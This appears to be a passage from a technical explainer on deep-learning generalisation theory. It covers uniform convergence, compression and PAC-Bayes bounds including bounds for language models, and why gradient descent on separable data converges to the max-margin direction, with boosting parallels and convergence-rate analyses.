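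A truly one-sided bound would avoid this problem, because it only has to rule out error on the sample far below the population error, and the classifier's error on the mirrored data is far above it. But existing techniques control both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter consider it non-trivial to make them one-sided.

Their result also leaves open training with explicit regularisation and methods that don't use uniform convergence, such as algorithmic stability. It doesn't rule out bounds for a modified model either. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights, good accuracy and a small bound, but the theorem implies that nobody can extend that bound to the original classifier.

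This failure is consistent with the classical result that learnable classes have uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability is a property of a whole problem, whereas the failure concerns one algorithm on one distribution. For deep networks in general, Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations specific to the training set, which would loosen the bound without making predictions worse.

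### Preferring some models in advance

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that generalisation theory had an answer to the random-label experiments all along. The argument starts from a small change to the finite-class proof. That proof gives every model the same share of the failure probability δ. We can instead choose a prior before seeing the data, a set of positive numbers P(h) that add up to at most 1, and give model h the share P(h)δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

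R(h) ≤ L(h) + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n) for every h

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. If P(h) = 1/|H| for every model h, it reduces to the one-sided version of the finite-class bound. With an uneven prior, the class can even be infinite, and the models we favoured in advance still have small gaps.

A natural choice of P favours models with short descriptions. If a fixed compression scheme stores h in C bits, P(h) can be about 2^(−C), and log 1/P(h) is then about 0.69C. (The exact formula includes a small correction so that the probabilities don't add up to more than 1.) With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a gap of at most 24 percentage points. Counting every setting of the weights gives a useless bound of 19, or 1,900 points.

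This kind of bound also separates true labels from random ones. If a network has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes, we can use it to recover those labels from the images, so on average its compressed file can't be shorter than the labels themselves, about 166,000 bits. Putting that into the formula gives a bound of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. Zhang and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to find a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple, and Wilson replies that compressed size is one.

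Wilson calls the underlying idea a soft inductive bias, which means allowing a very flexible class of models but preferring some of them. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with penalties that increase with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve because the high powers are heavily penalised, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. A model's ability to fit noise is therefore no evidence that it will generalise badly.

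PAC-Bayes bounds extend the formula from a single model to a probability distribution Q over models. The term log 1/P(h) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q departs from the prior. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, and the penalty is smaller than it would be for one exact setting. Wilson cites a 2022 bound that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

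Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to the countable-hypothesis bound in their examples, because the bound's proof works in both directions if we allow for an extra log 2. In their linear example, the weights contain the noise from every training input, and most such classifiers need a long description under any prior fixed in advance. This doesn't contradict the non-vacuous values, which come from other networks and data, often after researchers compressed the networks. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may remove the fluctuations that make the bound vacuous.

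### Bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest with more than 800 million weights. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its log loss can be arbitrarily large, so they capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. They treated whole documents as the examples because the tokens within a document aren't independent.

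A training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so the compression had to be extreme. Lotfi and colleagues trained far fewer numbers than there were weights, and these numbers determined how the weights changed from their random starting values. With this compression, larger models got better bounds. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models produced ungrammatical text. It bounds the loss token by token and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

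Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the token-level bound and tested it on Pythia, an open family of language models. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, close to the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Stored at 3 bits per weight, such a model needs only 3/20 of a bit, or about 0.1 nats, for each training token. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

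The paper's worked example uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats per token. The largest term in the bound is this loss times the 0.1 nats of description, or about 1.2. Smoothing the predictions, rounding the weights and the variation of the loss add about 0.6, so the bound on the gap is 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8. This is equivalent to guessing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for the training loss and 50,000 for uniform guessing.

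The guarantee applies only to a rounded and smoothed version of the model, and only to fresh draws of the next token after contexts from the training text, not to new documents. On the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that the bound improved with model size, because larger models lost less accuracy when rounded and their losses varied less from token to token.

Researchers have since applied such bounds to models that learn from automatically checked answers (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) and to models that grade other models' outputs (*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, 2026). But a test set is usually better if we only want to know how well a network performs. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds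 for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

### Why is the trained model compressible?

These bounds arguably explain generalisation because they connect it to something we can measure without a test set, a connection that a test score does not provide. If a model fits the training data and compresses well, the theorem guarantees that it generalises.

The theorem applies to any model, however we found it. Wilson's recipe is to train the model with any optimiser, then put its training loss and file size into the formula. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise notes that any procedure can be used to choose the model.

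Liu and colleagues used SGD to train two ResNet18 networks from different starting points. The one that started from weights trained on random labels had a generalisation gap of 44 points. For the countable-hypothesis bound to hold, this network can't be compressed below 28,000 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes. The bound doesn't explain why SGD found this solution from one starting point and a much better one from the other.

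Larger networks seem to tend more strongly towards compressible solutions, and Wilson calls the reason "a fascinating open question". One suggestion is that flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, take up a greater share of the possible weight settings as networks grow. Flat solutions are easier to compress because their weights need less precision. If this is right, the architecture explains the tendency more than SGD does.

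Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. The length of a model's description depends on the code we use, and the theorem holds for any code fixed in advance. A perverse code could give short descriptions to convoluted networks, and the bound would still be valid because it only requires that few models have short descriptions, but it would be useless for the networks that training produces. Under an ordinary code, the bound is tight only if models that fit the data are also compressible, which they argue is an assumption about the learning problem. The usual justification is that real data are highly structured. This is plausible and fits the contrast with random labels, but it isn't part of the theorem. It also isn't enough on its own, since Liu and colleagues' two networks learned from the same data.

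Finzi and colleagues partly derived compressibility from training itself. For each training token, they subtracted the final model's loss from the loss when the model trained on that token, then summed these differences to estimate how much information the weights take in. For the Pythia models, this total grew roughly like the square root of the number of weights, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the weights, so the information per token falls as models get larger. But the calculation starts from the measured loss curve, and a curve of a different shape would have given a different answer. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

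## Why does gradient descent on separable data converge to the max-margin direction?

Generalisation bounds do not explain why training finds a solution with the right property. For linear classifiers on separable data, we can explain this exactly by following step by step how gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction.

### The theorem

To shorten the formulas, we multiply each input by its label, so that w classifies example i correctly when w·xᵢ > 0. We also sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ). This only rescales the step size.

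Soudry and colleagues assume that the data are linearly separable and that the loss ℓ(u) is positive, smooth and decreasing towards zero, with a slope that does not vanish for badly misclassified examples. They also assume that the loss has an exponential tail, which means that for large u its slope is −e^(−u), up to a relative error that shrinks exponentially. Rescaling the data and the step size removes any constants. The exponential and logistic losses both have such a tail.

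The step size η is fixed and must be below 2/(βσ²), where β limits how fast the slope of ℓ can change and σ is the spectral norm of the input matrix. The exponential loss has no such β, but a similar condition that depends on the initial loss works instead.

The theorem then states that from any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin support vector machine solution, the shortest vector with ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The residual ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. Either way log t outgrows it, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy with several classes, where the limit is the multi-class support vector machine.

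### The loss goes to zero

Let v be any vector that separates the data. Then

v·∇L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ′(w·xᵢ) v·xᵢ

Every term is negative, because the loss is decreasing and v classifies every example correctly. The terms can't cancel, so the gradient isn't zero at any finite w.

But with a small enough step size, gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero, by the same argument as for non-convex losses. Since the terms can't cancel, every slope ℓ′(w·xᵢ) must approach zero, which happens only if every w·xᵢ grows without limit. So the loss goes to zero and the norm of w goes to infinity. This part of the argument doesn't require the loss to be convex or to have an exponential tail.

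It also gives no information about the margin, because any separating direction can bring the loss close to zero. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2007) points out that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost must therefore get its large margins from how it lowers the loss, and the same is true of gradient descent.

### The nearest examples dominate the gradient

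For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = Σᵢ e^(−w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Each example moves the weights in the direction xᵢ, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as w·xᵢ grows. In the earlier example of two crosses and two circles, multiplying each point by its label gives two copies each of (3, 1) and (1, 3).

Suppose the weights are (10, 0), so that the boundary is the vertical axis. Then w·x is 30 for (3, 1) and 10 for (1, 3), so the coefficient on (1, 3) in the next step is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the coefficient on (3, 1). The step goes almost exactly in the direction (1, 3), which turns the weights towards the diagonal. On the diagonal the two coefficients are equal and each step is a multiple of (1, 1), so further steps lengthen the weights without turning them.

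The same thing happens in general. Suppose the direction of the weights converges to some unit vector, and let g be their length. If one example lies at distance m from the limiting boundary and another at a greater distance m′, the nearer example's coefficient is roughly e^(g(m′−m)) times the other's. This ratio grows without limit as g does, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, matter.

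The weights at step t are the starting weights plus the sum of all updates from the examples. As this sum grows without limit, the starting weights and the contributions of examples farther from the boundary than the support vectors become negligible by comparison. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

### Why this gives the largest margin

We can rescale the limiting direction to a vector ŵ for which the nearest examples have ŵ·xᵢ = 1. We then have

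ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever ŵ·xᵢ > 1

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the support vector machine problem. For many problems such conditions don't guarantee an optimum, but here they do. Let v be any vector with v·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Then

v·ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ v·xᵢ ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ ŵ·xᵢ = ‖ŵ‖²

The second equality holds because αᵢ is zero except where ŵ·xᵢ = 1. Since v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, no vector v that meets the constraints is shorter than ŵ. Therefore ŵ has the largest margin. For the four points, ŵ = (1/4, 1/4), which is 1/16 of (3, 1) plus 1/16 of (1, 3).

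The same argument explains why w grows logarithmically. If w is about gŵ, the support vectors have w·xᵢ ≈ g, so the gradient shrinks like e^(−g). The growth rate of g is then proportional to e^(−g), so g is log t plus a constant.

This outline assumed that the direction converges, which a full proof has to establish. Soudry and colleagues substitute w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule and track the remainder ρ(t). At step t, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the leading part of the update. An example with ŵ·xᵢ = θ > 1 contributes about t^(−θ) at step t, and these contributions have a finite sum over all steps. Apart from a few degenerate datasets, the remaining terms also have a finite sum, so ρ(t) stays bounded.

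A dataset is degenerate if some support vector has αᵢ = 0. For example, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the shortest vector whose product with each is at least 1 is ŵ = (1, 0). This equals the first input, so the second has α₂ = 0 even though it also lies exactly at the margin. The second input keeps increasing w₂ at the rate e^(−w₁−w₂). Since w₁ is about log t, w₂ grows like log log t, which is only about 3.3 at t = 10¹². Moving the second input slightly left or right removes the degeneracy. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, a degenerate dataset has probability zero, which is what "almost all" means in the theorem.

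### An example with an exact solution

We can solve the training equations exactly for two examples at right angles. With labels folded in, let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 10), use the exponential loss and start from zero weights. We also make the steps infinitely small, so that t is continuous time and the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L(w). This gives

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁)

dw₂/dt = 10e^(−10w₂)

with the solution

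w₁ = log(1 + t)

w₂ = 0.1 log(1 + 100t)

The constraints of the support vector machine are w₁ ≥ 1 and 10w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, 0.1). If the theorem is right, w₂/w₁ should approach 0.1.

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.666 | 0.832 |
| 10³ | 6.91 | 1.15 | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | 0.167 | 0.986 |
| 10⁶ | 13.82 | 1.84 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.133 | 0.991 |
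| 10¹² | 27.63 | 3.22 | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² | 0.117 | 0.993 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

At the start, the negative gradient is x₁ + x₂ = (1, 10). The weights move mostly along the second axis because the second input is ten times as long as the first. This soon makes w·x₂ large, so the second example contributes far less to the gradient, and w·x₁ begins to catch up with w·x₂.

From then on, w·x₁ = log(1 + t) and w·x₂ = log(1 + 100t) differ by about log 100, or 4.6. Both keep growing while their difference stays the same, so their ratio tends to 1. The direction of w therefore converges to the max-margin direction, in which the two examples are equally far from the boundary. The residual ρ(t) tends to (0, 0.46), which maintains the difference of about 4.6.

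Between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶ the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the distance of w₂/w₁ from its limit only halves. That distance is close to 0.2/log₁₀ t, so halving it again requires squaring t. In this example the slow convergence has little effect on the margin, which is already within 1% of its largest value at t = 10³. This may not be true of other datasets.

### Starting point, step size and intercept

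The starting point doesn't affect the limiting direction. If we start the two-example problem from (0, 2) instead of the origin, the second weight becomes

w₂ = 0.1 log(e²⁰ + 100t)

It barely moves until t is in the millions. At t = 10³ the ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.289, compared with 0.167 for the run started from the origin. At t = 10⁶ the ratios are 0.146 and 0.133, and by t = 10¹² both are 0.117.

Training can't change the part of the weights at right angles to the inputs, so with squared loss the starting point always matters. Here, the rest of the weights grow without limit, so the unchanged part eventually becomes negligible relative to the rest, but this takes a long time. If the two inputs had a third feature equal to zero and w₃ started at 5, it would stay at 5. At t = 10¹² it would still be 18% of w₁, enough to affect predictions on new inputs whose third feature is not zero.

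The step size matters even less, if it is small enough for the loss to converge. Soudry and colleagues show that the residual converges for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the data, and they give an equation for its limit. Multiplying the step size by ten adds ŵ log 10 to this limit, which has the same effect as training for ten times as long.

Adding an intercept changes the result. The theorem covers classifiers of the form w·x, whose boundary passes through the origin. The usual way to add an intercept b is to give every input an extra feature equal to 1, and the theorem then applies in the enlarged space. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone.

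Gradient descent and the standard support vector machine can choose different boundaries even in one dimension. Suppose a positive example lies at 5 and a negative one at −1. The support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2, with w = 1/3 and b = −2/3, so w² + b² is about 0.56. The constraints also hold with w = 1/2 and b = −1/2, which gives a smaller sum of 0.5, so gradient descent puts the boundary at 1.

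### The tail of the loss

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) explains the role of the loss by comparing gradient descent with the weight vector that has the lowest loss among those of length at most B. The paper proves that the direction of this vector converges as B grows if and only if the direction of gradient descent converges, and that the two limits are the same. The proof covers separable data, any convex loss that decreases to zero, and any small enough step size. In this setting, we can therefore find the limiting direction of gradient descent, if it exists, by working out which direction has the lowest loss when the weight vector is very long.

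Suppose the loss is exponential and a weight vector of length B points in a direction with margin m. The example nearest the decision boundary contributes e^(−Bm) to the loss, and all n examples together contribute at most ne^(−Bm). A direction with a larger margin m′ therefore has a lower loss whenever B(m′ − m) exceeds log n. For 50,000 examples and margins of 1 and 0.9, this happens once B reaches about 108. As B grows, smaller differences in margin are enough to guarantee a lower loss, so the direction with the lowest loss at length B converges to the max-margin direction.

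Now suppose that the loss is 1/u for large u. At length B, the loss in a direction v is

(1/B) Σᵢ 1/(v·xᵢ)

Increasing B reduces the loss of every direction by the same factor, so the nearest examples never dominate the loss and the best direction depends on all the examples. In the two-example problem, the training equations become dw₁/dt = 1/w₁² and dw₂/dt = 0.1/w₂² once both examples are well classified. The weights then grow like (3t)^(1/3) and (0.3t)^(1/3), so w₂/w₁ tends to 0.46 instead of 0.1, and the margin tends to 0.907 instead of 0.995.

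The gap can be much larger if one kind of example is common. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose max-margin direction is the diagonal, and suppose the training set contains 1,000 copies of the first. With the exponential loss, the copies add log 1,000 to w₁, which doesn't change the limiting direction. With the loss 1/u, the limiting direction is (10, 1), which has a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.71. Ji and colleagues prove that for the loss u^(−b), some datasets have a largest margin that doesn't depend on n, but training approaches a direction whose margin is of order n^(−1/(b+1)).

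Ji and colleagues also construct a convex, decreasing loss that switches between e^(−u) and 1/u infinitely often. With this loss the direction oscillates forever, so whether the direction converges at all depends on the loss.

The loss doesn't need an exactly exponential tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent still converges to the max-margin direction if the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of 1/u, as e^(−√u) does. The general theorem needs some technical conditions and assumes that the weights and the gradients converge in direction. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which support vector machines use, doesn't give the same guarantee. It is exactly zero once every w·xᵢ is at least 1, so gradient descent without regularisation typically stops at a finite solution that depends on where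 it started.

The comparison with the lowest-loss vector extends to data that are only partly separable. Ji and colleagues divide the training set into examples that conflict with one another and examples that some direction can classify correctly without affecting the conflicting ones. The weights converge to a finite point in the space that the conflicting examples span. They grow without limit at right angles to that space, and their direction converges whenever the direction of the lowest-loss vector does.

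### Stochastic gradients

With a fixed step size η, SGD usually can't converge exactly, because the randomness of its steps keeps moving the weights around near a minimum. This is why the standard bound contains the term ηG²/2, which more steps don't reduce. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, 2018) proves that on separable data the training loss does converge to zero if the fixed step size is small enough. If the loss also has an exponential tail, the direction of the weights converges to the same max-margin direction as in gradient descent for almost all datasets.

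The proof depends on the fact that the gradients of different examples can't cancel. Let v be the unit vector in the max-margin direction and γ its margin. Every example moves the weights along v by at least γ times the size of its slope |ℓ′(w·xᵢ)|, so

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ γ Σᵢ |ℓ′(w·xᵢ)|

On separable data, when the full gradient is small, every example's gradient must be small too, so the noise in SGD fades as the loss falls. In a regression problem with no exact fit, the examples' gradients cancel at the minimum without being zero, so each random step moves the weights away from it again.

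For a training set of n examples, Nacson and colleagues obtain

w(t) = ŵ log(ηt/n) + ρ(t)

with a bounded residual. SGD uses only part of the data at each step, so it could in principle drift away from the path of gradient descent. They show that the difference stays bounded while the weights grow, which means that it has no effect on the limiting direction.

The two-example problem shows why the randomness matters little. Since the inputs are at right angles, a step that uses x₁ changes only w₁, and a step that uses x₂ changes only w₂. After a million steps, SGD has used x₁ about 500,000 times, give or take 500. The weight w₁ depends on the logarithm of this number, and a deviation of 500 changes the logarithm by only 0.001.

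The result covers both common ways of choosing examples. If SGD draws a random batch at every step, it converges with probability one, and the largest step size covered by the proof is proportional to the batch size. If SGD instead goes through the whole training set in each epoch, it converges for every possible order of the examples, even an adversarial one. But the proof then requires a much smaller step size, with a limit roughly inversely proportional to the number of batches per epoch.

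Unlike the one-pass guarantee, this theorem covers a training set that SGD reuses, but it places no bound on the error on new data.

### The parallel with boosting

Boosting researchers had found a closely related bias years earlier. AdaBoost takes a weighted vote among simple rules called weak classifiers. In each round, it weights every training example in proportion to e^(−u), where u is the example's current score, which is positive if the vote is correct. It then selects the weak classifier with the lowest weighted error and increases that classifier's coefficient. The exponential weights concentrate on the examples that the vote classifies least confidently, as they do in the gradient of the exponential loss.

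AdaBoost minimises the same exponential loss but changes one coefficient at a time, a method called coordinate descent. Its margin is measured using the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 norm) instead of their Euclidean length. On a single example (1, 2), gradient descent from zero moves in the direction (1, 2). Coordinate descent changes only the second coefficient, where the loss is steeper, so it moves in the direction (0, 1). The first direction has the largest margin under Euclidean length, and the second has the largest margin under the L1 norm.

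For a long time it was unclear whether AdaBoost always reaches the largest L1 margin. Rudin and colleagues had settled the question in earlier work with an example in which AdaBoost cycles through the same weak classifiers for ever and its margin stays well below the maximum. In their 2007 paper they determined how bad this can be. If the largest possible margin is r, and each round may use any weak classifier that is good enough, AdaBoost's final margin can be as low as about

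−log(1 − r²) / log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For r = 0.5 this is 0.26, just over half the maximum. Rätsch and Warmuth had already proved that it can't be lower.

AdaBoost can miss the largest margin because of the size of its steps. It increases a coefficient by at least a fixed amount in every round, however small the loss has become, whereas gradient descent's steps shrink with the gradient. Zhang and Yu's *Boosting with early stopping* (2005) shows that boosting with small steps approaches a maximum-margin separator. *AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2013) concludes that only the choice of step sizes can stop AdaBoost from reaching the largest margin.

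Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that multiplying AdaBoost's steps by a small constant s is enough to get close to the largest margin. For the exponential loss and one of the step-size rules in the paper, the margin after enough rounds t is at least

r(1 − s/2) − log n/(tsr)

A small s brings the first term close to r, and many rounds make the second term negligible. In a problem from Rudin and colleagues' work, with eight examples and eight weak classifiers, half steps reached the largest margin but full steps did not, and the change came at s of about 0.92. Telgarsky's results also cover the logistic loss, which has the same tail as the exponential loss.

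Boosting also provides some evidence on whether larger margins improve predictions. Rudin and colleagues made AdaBoost reach different margins on the same dataset and found that test error fell sharply as the margin increased. But they also describe experiments in which Breiman's arc-gv, which does reach the largest margin, had larger margins than AdaBoost but worse test error. Reyzin and Schapire later found that arc-gv had used more complex weak classifiers. When they controlled for this complexity, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had much larger margins over the training set as a whole and generally did better on test data.

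## Does training last long enough for the limit to matter?

The max-margin theorem describes the result of infinitely many training steps, but every real run stops after finitely many. The closer the classifier's direction is to the limit when training stops, the better the theorem describes the classifier, but the training loss is a poor guide to how close it is.

### Two very different rates

Soudry and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent with a fixed step size on separable data, the loss falls like 1/t. The distance between w(t)/‖w(t)‖ and the max-margin direction shrinks more slowly, like 1/log t, or log log t/log t for degenerate datasets. The margin also approaches its maximum like 1/log t.

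Both rates follow from w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). A support vector's loss is proportional to e^(−log t), which is 1/t. The error in the direction comes from ρ(t), which is usually bounded, so it shrinks like 1/log t. Reducing this error tenfold therefore requires log t to grow tenfold. If the loss is 10⁻³, it would have to fall to about 10⁻³⁰, which takes about 10²⁷ times as many steps.

The number of training examples n matters too. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, prove that for the exponential loss the error is at most of order log n/log t, and that some datasets reach this rate. Their example amounts to one input at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2), after multiplying each input by its label. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), because the single input is the only support vector. But early in training the copies dominate the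 gradient and push w₂ up, and it never comes back down.

With infinitely small steps we can solve the training equations. For n = 1,000, w₂ levels off at 29, and w₁ has to outgrow it:

| Time t | Average training loss | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 39° |
| 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 17° |
| 10¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10° |

Here t is roughly the number of steps of size 1. In this example, the margin converges sooner than the direction. At t = 10⁹, the margin is within 5% of its maximum, but the direction is still 17° from its limit, and predictions on new inputs depend on the direction.

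A different loss function would not help much. Nacson and colleagues compared a broad family of losses that also lead to the max-margin direction and found that, with a fixed step size, none improves on the 1/log t rate of the exponential tail. For example, if the loss's slope falls like e^(−u²), their upper bound on the margin's error shrinks only like 1/√(log t).

### A long run on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues suggest that slow convergence could explain why it helps to continue training after the training error reaches zero. To illustrate this, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, using SGD with momentum, a constant step size and no explicit regularisation.

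| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though validation loss more than doubled. But 3.3 of those 3.5 points came by epoch 400, when the network was still getting a few training images wrong, so ordinary fitting could account for them. Over the next 3,600 epochs the error fell by only 0.2 points, or about 20 images in a set of 10,000. It had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, so a change of 0.2 could easily be chance.

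The theorem assumes a linear classifier with fixed inputs, so it doesn't cover this network, where the inputs to the last layer change as the earlier layers learn. Soudry and colleagues note that it would apply to the last layer if those inputs stopped changing and were linearly separable. They saw the length of the last layer's weights grow roughly logarithmically, as the theorem predicts for a linear model, but they report no margins. The training loss in the table fell by a factor of about 3,300 while the number of epochs grew by a factor of 80, which is faster than 1/t.

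The run shows that validation error and validation loss can move in opposite directions in a deep network, as the theory predicts for linear models. Showing that a growing margin caused the late improvement would also require margin measurements and repeated runs, and ideally a comparison in which the margin stopped growing while training continued.

### Why validation loss can rise while error falls

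A classifier with zero training error usually still gets some new examples wrong. Suppose the max-margin classifier ŵ misclassifies a validation example x, so that ŵ·x = −a for some a > 0 once x is multiplied by its label. Then w(t)·x is about −a log t, and the logistic loss on that example is about a log t. The loss on correctly classified examples goes to zero but is never negative, so it can't offset this growth. Soudry and colleagues prove that a single such example makes the total validation loss grow at least like log t.

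If a model gets 88 of 100 validation examples right with w·x = 2 and 12 wrong with w·x = −2, its average logistic loss is 0.37. If training then corrects three of the mistakes and makes the weights three times as long, the products become 6 and −6. The error falls from 12% to 9%, but the average loss rises to 0.54 because the loss on each remaining mistake rises from 2.1 to about 6.

The CIFAR-10 numbers fit this account. If we attribute all of the validation loss to the misclassified images, it averages about 4 per mistake at epoch 50 and 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 means the network gave the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

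Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop. This makes sense if we only need the predicted labels. If we also use the predicted probabilities, for instance to decide when a doctor should check a diagnosis, the rising loss is a real problem because it means the classifier is becoming more confident in its mistakes.

### Larger steps as the gradient shrinks

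Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction slowly because its steps become tiny. For the exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, the length of the gradient is between γL and L, where L is the loss and γ is the largest possible margin. With a fixed learning rate, the steps therefore shrink as fast as the loss does.

Nacson and colleagues compensated by dividing the gradient by the loss:

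w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) ∇L(w(t)) / L(w(t))

With η(t) = 1/√(t+1), the margin comes within order (log t)/√t of its maximum. Ji and Telgarsky kept η(t) constant at 1 and improved this to (log n)/t. They also proved that the direction converges at the same rate for almost all datasets.

Each of these normalised steps moves the weights by at least γ along the max-margin direction, so the length of the weights grows in proportion to t instead of log t. The part of the weights perpendicular to that direction stays bounded, at order log n. In the example with 999 copies, 10,000 normalised steps bring the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction down to about 1.6°. With a fixed step size of 1, gradient descent would need about 10⁴⁹ steps to get as close.

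Dividing the gradient by the loss L is the same as using a step size of 1/L, which grows exponentially during training. Ji and Telgarsky note that such steps are rare in practice and that it is unclear whether they would work in deep learning. Nacson and colleagues tried normalised steps on neural networks, using the whole training set at each step. Test error fell from 1.91% to 1.4% for a two-layer network on MNIST, and from 9.90% to 6.93% for a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10.

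These gains may not come from larger margins. On MNIST, ordinary gradient descent had stalled at a higher training loss, so normalisation may have helped just by fitting the training data better. On CIFAR-10, the usual combination of SGD, momentum and weight decay had an error of 4.45%, lower than either method.

### Large steps and a faster loss

Other researchers have used large steps to reduce the loss faster. For the logistic loss with inputs of norm at most 1, a fixed step size below 8 guarantees that the training loss falls at every step. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) that gradient descent still drives the loss toward zero with any larger fixed step size η. The loss may go up and down at first, but for large η this phase ends within a number of steps proportional to η. The loss then falls like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic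 factors.

If we plan to take T steps, a step size proportional to T gives a final loss of order 1/T², again up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset on which no fixed step size can beat order 1/T if the loss has to fall at every step.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that a step size of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The exponent depends on the margin and on how many dimensions the data span, and can be large. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, combined large steps with division by the loss. If η is large enough, the average of the weight vectors after 1/γ² steps (100 for a margin of 0.1) has an arbitrarily small loss. They also proved that, with enough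 training examples, no method based only on such full-batch gradients is guaranteed to separate the data in fewer than order 1/γ² steps.

None of these guarantees implies a faster approach to the max-margin direction, because large steps can reduce the loss just by lengthening the weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When η is proportional to T, their bound on the length of the weights is also of order T, which is too large for them to prove a good margin.

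After one step of gradient descent, the weights can point in a different direction from the max-margin solution. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs is (1, 0) and the other 999 are (0.8, 0.6). The max-margin direction lies halfway between the two. Starting from zero, the first step on the logistic loss moves the weights to η/2 times the average input. They then point almost exactly along (0.8, 0.6), about 18° from the max-margin direction.

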